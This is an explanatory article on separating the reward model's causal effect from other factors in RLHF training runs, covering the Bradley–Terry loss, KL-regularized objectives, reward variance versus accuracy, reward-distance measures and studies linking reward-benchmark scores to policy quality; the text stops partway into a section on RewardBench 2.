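# Separating the effect of the reward model from the other causes of RLHF outcomes

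## What are the parts of an RLHF run, and what does it mean for one of them to cause the outcome?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then trains to write answers that score high. Researchers extended the method from games and control tasks to language models in 2019, and it became widely known with ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way.

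Two models trained by RLHF rarely differ in their reward model alone, so if one is more truthful or more long-winded than the other, the reward model isn't necessarily the cause, even though it supplies the target of training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that published work differs in its data, algorithms and evaluations, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. It identifies four components: the preference data, the learning algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in the last stage of training. A fuller list also includes the base model, the weight of a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, and chance.

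### One run from start to finish

Most later work modifies OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes in detail. The recipe starts from a base model, GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labelers. This step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate those answers by raising the probability of each one. The resulting model is the initial policy. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for picking actions, and here an action is a whole response.) Not every pipeline includes SFT. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) omitted it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apart from a light procedure that they likened to prompting.

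The preference data come next. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labels are noisy; two labelers from the training team agreed about 73% of the time.

The reward model is itself a language model, except that its last layer outputs a single number instead of words. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that a person picks one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

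$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the labeler chose, $y_l$ the response that lost, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ the score of response $y$ from a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The function $\sigma$ turns a gap of any size into a probability. Training looks for the $\phi$ that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss,

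$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the preference data and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. If the chosen response scores one point higher, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because only gaps enter the formula.

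In the last stage the policy writes responses to another set of prompts, the policy prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, without human labels), and the reward model scores them. Training raises this objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

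In words, the objective is expected reward minus β times KL distance. $P$ is the set of policy prompts, $\theta$ the policy's parameters, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ the initial policy. The KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy shifts toward responses that the initial policy rarely gave. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this distance is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it has seen, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

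Real pipelines add to the formula. For example, OpenAI also kept training its InstructGPT models on pretraining text during this stage, because performance on standard language tests had declined without it.

If the policy could take any form at all, the objective would have an exact solution, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write as

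$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

with $Z(x)$ a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The initial policy, the reward model and β all sit in this one line. Reward and β appear only as a ratio, so doubling every score and doubling β together leaves the solution where it was. How strongly a reward model pulls on a policy is therefore not a property of the reward model alone.

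### Five ways to use the data

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible response, so practitioners approximate the solution or go around it.

| Method | What it does | Separate reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (proximal policy optimization) | Samples responses from the current policy, uses an extra trained network (the value function) to estimate how much better than expected each token was, and limits the size of each update | Yes |
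| RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) | Samples several responses per prompt and compares each score with the mean of the others; no value function | Yes |
| GRPO (group relative policy optimization) | Samples a group of responses per prompt, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation; no value function | Yes, or a program that checks answers |
| DPO (direct preference optimization) | Trains the policy on the preference pairs directly, with no sampling during training | No |
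| Best-of-N | Samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, with no training | Yes |

PPO needs the most memory of these. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) count up to four models loaded at once: the policy, the frozen initial policy, the value function and the reward model. Lambert notes in his 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that PPO and RLOO normally subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO normally adds it to the loss as a separate term. Switching from PPO to GRPO therefore also changes how the penalty works, even if β stays the same.

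With DPO the change is larger. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution so that the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the prompt term and leaves a loss on the policy itself. A switch from PPO to DPO therefore removes the separate reward model and the policy prompts, and it trains on a fixed set of old responses instead of fresh ones. If the outcome then differs, any of these changes may have contributed, so the switch doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer.

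### Potential outcomes

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists being able to evaluate the reward model in isolation as one benefit of the two-stage design. Researchers can, for instance, measure the share of held-out pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Such a test doesn't measure how the reward model affects a policy, and studying that effect requires a definition of cause.

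Statisticians have one in the potential outcomes framework, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply to preference labels. A patient has one outcome with a treatment and another without it. The causal effect is the difference between the two, and nobody ever observes both. The same idea carries over to whole training runs. Let $Y(r, c)$ be the outcome of a run with reward model $r$ and all other components $c$, where the outcome is anything one can measure on the finished policy, such as its share of true answers. The total effect of replacing $r$ with $r'$ is

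$$Y(r', c) - Y(r, c)$$

that is, the outcome the run would have had with one component swapped and the rest kept, minus the outcome it did have.

Unlike a doctor treating a patient, a laboratory can return to the same checkpoint and train again with another reward model, so the outcome under that reward model is missing mostly because another run costs money. But two runs with identical components and different random seeds produce somewhat different results. Fixing the seed hardly helps, because the runs diverge as soon as two reward models produce different updates. It therefore makes sense to compare averages over several seeds.

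A small example of the exact solution above has one prompt, two possible responses, one right and one wrong, and β equal to 1. The outcome is the probability of the right response after training. Before RLHF, an old base model gives the right response 10% of the time and a new one gives it 50% of the time. The gap between the right response's score and the wrong one's is 1 point under reward model A and 3 points under reward model B. Training multiplies the odds of the right response by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for A and 20.1 for B.

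| | With reward model A | With reward model B | Total effect of replacing A with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 23.2% | 69.1% | +45.9 points |
| New base model | 73.1% | 95.3% | +22.2 points |

The same swap adds about twice as many points on the old base model (45.9) as on the new one (22.2). This dependence on the base model is an interaction, and its size here is 22.2 − 45.9 = −23.7 points. Any statement of reward model B's effect therefore needs to specify the base model.

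Suppose one laboratory publishes the result for the old base model with reward model A, and another publishes the result for the new base model with reward model B. Readers see 23.2% and 95.3%, and may well credit the whole 72.1-point difference to the better reward model. The base model is a confound because it changed along with the reward model and affects the outcome by itself. Even if all four combinations are known, there is more than one way to divide the 72.1 points. Changing the reward model first adds 45.9 points, and then changing the base model adds 26.2; in the other order, the base model adds 49.9 and the reward model 22.2.

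### Which component feeds which

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. For an RLHF run with a separate reward model the arrows are these:

- Base model → initial policy → trained policy.
- Base model → reward model, in many pipelines. Ahmadian and colleagues note that the SFT model often serves as the starting point for both the reward model and the policy.
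- Preference data → reward model → trained policy.
- Preference data → initial policy, sometimes. Where no SFT model was available, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fitting a model to the preferred responses.
- Policy prompts, optimizer, β and random seed → trained policy.

A new base model can change the outcome directly, through the policy, and indirectly, through the reward model trained from it. But the policy's base model can also change without a change in the reward model's. InstructGPT used only reward models with 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training them at 175 billion could be unstable.

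InstructGPT also has dependencies that the list doesn't show. Most of the responses that labelers ranked came from the supervised policies, so the preference data depends on the policy. The team chose its final SFT checkpoint by reward model score, so the initial policy depends on a reward model. PPO's value function started as a copy of the reward model, so the optimizer depends on the reward model too. "Swap the reward model and keep the rest" can therefore mean more than one thing. An experimenter can keep the old checkpoint and value function initialization, or redo both with the new reward model. Both experiments are legitimate, but they may give different answers.

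About once a week, Bai and colleagues retrained the reward model and the policy on fresh comparisons, then used the new policy to collect the next batch from crowdworkers. A causal diagram cannot contain a cycle, so a diagram of this process needs a separate policy, reward model and dataset for each week.

### Why there is confounding when the experimenter sets everything

Confounding usually comes from choices outside the investigator's control. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer answers full of jargon, so their expertise affects both the prompts and the labels. A training run doesn't seem to have this problem, because the researcher sets every component and could change any one alone.

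But much of the available evidence consists of finished models, where the team is a common cause of every part. A team with more money or a later start tends to have a newer base model, more preference data, a bigger reward model and a better-tuned optimizer, all in the same release. The recipes collected in Lambert's RLHF Book differ in several parts at once, so comparing any two of the following models means comparing their whole recipes. InstructGPT used on the order of 10,000 instruction examples and ran reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, then finished with reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek R1 put large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems before its main round of supervised fine-tuning,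 and used preference reward models only at the end.

Releasing more models would not necessarily help. One of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's conditions for causal inference is that every combination of factors must have some chance of appearing in the data. If two factors are perfectly correlated, no analysis can separate their effects. If every team trains its reward model from its own base model, no number of published models will show how one team's reward model would have affected another team's policy.

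The problem also occurs within a single laboratory. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from Bai and colleagues' weekly updates, but those models had newer data, newer reward models and newer policies all at once. The team therefore ran another experiment that held dataset size and other hyperparameters fixed to remove confounders. Such a comparison measures the effect of updating at one setting of the other factors. The base models in the example show that an effect can halve or double at another setting.

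## What is reward model quality, and does it depend on the policy being trained?

In the example with two base models, the same reward model did better on both, though by different margins. If the ranking of reward models were the same for every policy, we could call one better without mentioning a policy, and a laboratory could measure that quality once, before any training. Most tests of reward models rely on this assumption. They count how many pairs of responses the reward model puts in the right order.

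### Accuracy and reward variance

For a prompt $x$, this pairwise accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}(r_\phi) = P_{\{y,y'\}\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big)=\mathrm{sign}\big(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

where $r_G$ is the gold reward (the standard that the experiment treats as true) and $Q$ is the source of the pairs. On-policy accuracy uses pairs that the initial policy wrote. Off-policy accuracy uses pairs from elsewhere, such as a public dataset.

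Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Reward variance measures that:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from policy $\pi$. The variance is large if the reward model gives clearly different scores to responses the policy often produces. The same reward model can therefore have high variance with one policy and low variance with another. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so comparing variances between reward models requires a common scale.

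An example with three possible responses shows how far the two measures can come apart.

| Response | Gold reward | Reward model A | Reward model B | Strong policy | Weak policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% | 10% |
| Half right | 0 | 0.98 | −1.00 | 69.9% | 10% |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.1% | 80% |

Reward model A ranks all three pairs correctly. B ranks two of the three correctly, because it puts gibberish above the half-right answer. But A gives nearly the same reward to the two responses that the strong policy writes, so its reward variance under that policy is only 0.004, compared with 0.84 for B.

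To see what this does to training, suppose that the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) for each response and that training takes very small steps uphill. The logit of response $y$ then changes at a rate of $\pi(y)\,(r_\phi(y)-\bar r_\phi)$, where $\bar r_\phi$ is the policy's mean score. The expected gold reward starts to rise at a rate of

$$\sum_y \pi_0(y)^2\,\big(r_\phi(y)-\bar r_\phi\big)\big(r_G(y)-\bar r_G\big)$$

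The KL penalty has no influence on this first step, since its slope is zero at the initial policy.

| | Variance, A | Variance, B | Initial rise in gold reward, A | Initial rise in gold reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong policy | 0.004 | 0.84 | 0.0016 | 0.176 |
| Weak policy | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.115 | 0.010 |

With the strong policy, gold reward starts to rise about 110 times faster under B, the reward model that makes a mistake, than under A. The mistake has little effect because this policy almost never writes gibberish. With the weak policy, which writes mostly gibberish, gold reward starts to rise more than 11 times faster under A. So here the ranking of the reward models depends on the policy.

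### What can be proved

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved three general results of this kind. They assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, while real training estimates each gradient from a few sampled responses.

The first result puts a floor under training time. Let $t_\delta$ be the time until the expected reward on some prompt has risen by $\delta$. Then

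$$t_\delta \;\geq\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r_\phi(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The bound holds for a rise in either the reward model's score or the gold reward. If the average variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The factor $C$ depends on $\delta$, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The theorem covers ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. The proof works because low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the policy can't quickly leave the flat region where it starts.

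Razin and colleagues acknowledge that if the network's sensitivity grew a lot during training, $C$ would fall and the bound would be weaker. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee fast progress when reward variance is high. *MMR1* (2025) proves a bound in the other direction for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. It shows that the expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. But that result covers only the reward used in training, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement in gold reward.

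The second result is that, for any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which gold reward takes arbitrarily long to rise by $\delta$. There is also a reward model with an accuracy of at most $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses, under which the same rise takes a time of order at most $1/\pi_0(y^*)$. With 1,000 possible responses, that is an accuracy of 0.2% or less. This reward model ranks one good response, $y^*$, at the top and gets the order of nearly all the others wrong, but the high score for $y^*$ is enough to move the policy there. The full theorem covers almost any two accuracy values, so it implies that accuracy alone doesn't determine the speed of training, not that accurate reward models are bad for training.

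The third result is that which reward model works faster depends on the policy being trained. In the example, there are two good responses and two reward models. Each reward model gives a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. One family of policies produces the first good response fairly often and the second almost never, and another family does the reverse. Each reward model increases gold reward quickly for the family that already produces its high-scoring response fairly often, and arbitrarily slowly for the other. All these policies start with the same expected gold reward, so the difference can't come from some of them being stronger.

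The second and third results assume a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every response, as in the example above. Raising the probability of one response then affects similar ones only because probabilities must add up to one. A real network shares its parameters among responses, so it may escape from a flat region more easily. The proofs also show only that such reward models exist. Whether the reward models people train differ in this way is an empirical question.

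Reward model quality also depends on the optimization method. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. So in the example, A is at least as good as B for best-of-N with either policy.

### Seven rewards for one policy

In their first experiment, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on instruction data and used the result as the initial policy. They trained five reward models from the same checkpoint, each on different preference data. The initial policy generated the response pairs for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, and the remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, a public reward model, labeled all the pairs and served as the gold reward.

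A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores shrunk by a factor of 1,000 on half of the policy prompts. This keeps the ranking within each prompt, so accuracy stays perfect, but the policy has almost nothing to learn from on those prompts. For comparison, the team trained on the unaltered gold reward.

Each reward model's scores were divided by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, to put all the scores on one scale. The total variance is then 1, and the reward variance is roughly the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which training can't exploit.

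| Reward used in training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The team trained a policy on each reward three times with RLOO. Gold reward rose much more slowly under the perfectly accurate reward model than under less accurate ones. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.834 with the gain in gold reward. On-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.283 with the gain in gold reward, and off-policy accuracy had one of −0.507. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in gold reward best, with a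 correlation of 0.940.

These coefficients come from only six reward models, one of which was included because it combines perfect accuracy with low reward variance. That model alone lowers the correlation for accuracy, and Razin and colleagues note that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship. Among the other five, reward variance and on-policy accuracy both rise with the share of on-policy data and rank the models in the same order, so we couldn't tell from those five alone which property helped.

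The repeats in the appendix, all with the smaller Pythia-1B, are less impressive:

| Setting | Variance and training-reward gain | Variance and gold gain | Variance with accuracy, and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, other fine-tuning data | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, other gold reward | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.732 |
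| Pythia-1B, other normalization | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.808 |

Variance still predicts how fast the policy raises the score it trains on, as the first theorem suggests. It is a much weaker predictor of gold reward on its own, and in most settings it has to be combined with accuracy. In the third row, all five trained reward models had similar variances (0.685 to 0.755), so variance could explain little of the difference in their results.

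The ranking of the rewards also depended on how long training lasted. In the first couple of epochs, optimizing some of the trained reward models raised gold reward faster than optimizing the gold reward itself. With longer training, gold reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may fall. A team that stops early could therefore be right to choose a different reward model from a team that trains for longer. Policies trained with more accurate reward models tended to reach a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance.

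### Four reward models crossed with several policies

The second experiment tests the claim about policies more directly. Razin and colleagues took four public reward models and used each to train several initial policies, some of which they had fine-tuned themselves and some of which the developer had already instruction-tuned. The reward models scored 90.9 (GRM-Llama-3.2-3B), 88.4 (GRM-Gemma-2-2B), 74.5 (RM-Tulu-V2-8B) and 65.4 (RM-Gemma-2B) on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test. They trained the policies with RLOO, then repeated part of the experiment with GRPO. The table gives the mean gain in gold reward over three runs.

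| Initial policy | Optimizer | GRM-Gemma | GRM-Llama | RM-Tulu | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | RLOO | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | GRPO | 0.131 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | RLOO | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | GRPO | 0.290 | 0.281 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | RLOO | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
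| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GRPO | 0.150 | 0.159 | 0.139 | 0.140 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | RLOO | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | RLOO | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | RLOO | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Under RLOO, a different reward model did best for each of the three smallest policies. Some of these leads are too small to count. On Pythia-1B, for instance, GRM-Gemma's lead over RM-Tulu is smaller than the spread between repeated runs. RM-Tulu clearly leads on the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B under RLOO, but under GRPO all four reward models perform about equally on that policy.

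One reversal does hold up under both optimizers. RM-Tulu beat GRM-Llama on Pythia-1B and lost to it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each time by more than the spread between runs. GRM-Llama always came first on the three larger policies, so the evidence for reversals comes from policies with about a billion parameters.

Choosing by reward variance alone would not have identified the reward models that did best on gold reward. RM-Gemma had the highest variance with every policy and produced the largest gain in the training reward, but it had the lowest on-policy accuracy (64% to 68%) and never came first on gold reward.

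The total effect of swapping reward models can thus change sign with the initial policy. Replacing GRM-Llama with RM-Tulu under RLOO changes the gold gain by +0.025 on Pythia-1B and by −0.027 on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The two numbers are on somewhat different scales because the team normalized rewards separately for each policy, but this doesn't affect their signs. A claim about the effect of reward model quality therefore needs to specify the policy and, given the first experiment, the length of training.

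### Building the policy into the measure

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that measuring a reward model's accuracy on responses from the policy's own model did little to make accuracy a better predictor of RLHF outcomes. The paper used ten reward models trained on data with different shares of flipped labels, and each served in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. It measured outcomes by regret, the gold reward that a policy loses by training on an imperfect reward model instead of on the gold reward. Reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different regret. When the test responses came from the policy's own model, the rank correlation between accuracy and regret rose from 0.610 to 0.648 for PPO but fell from 0.753 to 0.644 for best-of-N.

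*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026), a follow-up by the group that proved the variance theorems, examines how individual reward errors affect training. Some do harm, such as a high score for a bad response, and some hardly matter, such as a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes. Others help. Suppose the best response has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the initial policy writes the mediocre one far more often than the best. Training on the gold reward first moves nearly all probability onto the mediocre response, and progress then stalls because the gradient is tiny when the policy is nearly certain to write one response. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this delay. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily large for a policy in which raising the probability of one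 response doesn't directly raise that of similar ones. If the mediocre and best responses resemble each other, favoring the mediocre one first need not do any harm.

In a related experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, using a program to check whether it met them. One reward scheme gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. When it initially met both about equally often, the two schemes tended to work equally well. So whether partial credit is a good reward depends partly on what the policy can already do.

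Shang and colleagues used their analysis to define a corrected accuracy. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every worse response still scores below the policy's average, because such responses generally don't gain probability. Across four policies and 13 reward models, this measure usually predicted the gold gain better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. There is good evidence that reward model quality depends on the policy, but nobody yet has a reliable way to compute that quality in advance.

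### Distances between reward functions

Another line of work, mostly on games and simulated robots, tries to measure how far a learned reward function is from the true one without using a policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give a good reason for this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. When a policy turns out badly, we can't tell from the result alone whether the reward function was wrong or the optimizer failed to maximize it.

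Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes shaping, which means changes to the reward that leave the best policy as it was. It then computes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations, the coverage distribution. The distance limits regret:

$$\text{regret} \;\leq\; \frac{16K\,\lVert r_G\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(r_\phi, r_G)$$

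Here regret is the gap in gold reward between the best policy for $r_G$ and the best policy for $r_\phi$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards, and $\lVert r_G\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the gold reward. $K$ is large if either policy often reaches situations that the coverage distribution rarely contains.

The EPIC distance is independent of the policy only if the coverage, meaning the weight given to each response, is chosen independently of the policy. In the three-response example, EPIC reduces to the correlation formula, because the only possible shaping is a constant added to every score. With equal weight on all three responses, reward model A is 0.25 from the gold reward and B is 0.50. With weights taken from the strong policy, A is 0.62 away and B is 0.05.

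A reward function can closely match the true reward on the data used to compare them and still produce poor policies. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a maze task. Their Mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's routes, but policies trained on it had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward. The distance rose to 0.397 when measured on a mixture of expert and random routes, which exposed the problem.

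In the same maze, a reward function could work for one policy and fail for another. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a reward function and a policy together. The policies trained alongside two such reward functions scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished reward functions scored −27.3 and −30.7. The reward functions were probably reasonable on the routes that the first policies took and wrong on the routes that an untrained policy tries.

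In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object that EPIC's wider coverage means evaluating learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) aim for a stricter guarantee. For a tiny number $\epsilon$, the rewards $\epsilon R$ and $-\epsilon R$ are almost equal at every point, but they rank all policies in opposite orders. A low average error can therefore lead to the worst possible choice of policy. STARC distances standardize both rewards, including their scale, before comparing them. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and it bounds the worst-case regret from above and below. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared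 with 0.778 for EPIC.

That experiment measured regret between optimal policies, so it assumes that the optimizer reaches the best policy. An RLHF run usually stops after a few epochs, well before that point. Shang and colleagues point out that an error can slow training even if it preserves the ranking of policies, and can speed training up even if it changes the ranking. A reward function could therefore be at distance zero from the gold reward and still be the slower choice for training a particular policy on a fixed budget.

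## Do reward models that score higher on tests produce better policies?

Teams rarely train a policy on every candidate reward model. Instead, they pick one that scores well on a benchmark. Lambert and Calandra questioned this practice early on, in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023). A reward model learns to predict labels, a policy learns to raise the reward model's score, and evaluators judge the policy by a third standard. Progress on one of these objectives need not carry over to the others, a problem Lambert and Calandra called objective mismatch.

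Several groups have trained policies with different reward models while keeping the rest of the run fixed. Some found a strong correlation between the reward model's test score and the policy's quality, and others found almost none.

### Nine reward models judged by human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used DPO to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on preference pairs built from a different public reward model's scores. The original model first wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored all of them. For each reward model, the chosen response was the one it scored highest, and the rejected response was the one at a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine reward models.

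The team put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days. In the table, accuracy means agreement with earlier Arena votes, which are part of the team's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

| Reward model | Accuracy | Arena score of the policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
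| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (starting model) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
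| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The best and worst policies are 44 points apart, which on the usual scale for such scores means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored about the same as the starting policy. The intervals cover only the noise in the votes. The team trained one policy per reward model, so it is unknown how much these scores would change with another random seed.

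Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores better than the benchmark's other measures did. The highest correlation was 0.77, or 0.80 when the team rated each reward model by the kinds of prompt it handled worst. But nine reward models can't pin a correlation down. The usual approximate interval converts $r$ to $z=\tanh^{-1}(r)$, which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For $r = 0.77$ and $n = 9$, the 95% interval runs from

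$$\tanh\!\big(1.02 - 1.96/\sqrt{6}\big) = 0.22 \quad\text{to}\quad \tanh\!\big(1.02 + 1.96/\sqrt{6}\big) = 0.95$$

The true correlation could therefore be weak or nearly perfect.

Even this interval is too optimistic, because 0.77 is the best result out of many. PPE examined 25 combinations of task and measure and another 49 of prompt category and measure. With nine reward models, a measure unrelated to the outcome reaches 0.77 about 0.8% of the time. Among 74 independent, unrelated measures, the chance that at least one reaches 0.77 is about 43%. PPE's measures overlap a lot, so the real chance is lower, but it isn't negligible.

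Much of the result also depends on the two Athene reward models. The accuracies in the table have a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena scores, which falls to 0.28 without those two models. Athene and PPE share several authors, so the Athene models may suit Arena's voters better than other reward models do.

In this pipeline a reward model only ranks a fixed set of responses. The size of its scores, and therefore its reward variance, does not affect training, and it never has to score what the policy writes later. In both respects the experiment is closer to best-of-N than to PPO. Frick and colleagues limit their conclusion to one base model and to DPO.

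### Best-of-N and PPO give different answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models in both uses. On most items in the benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

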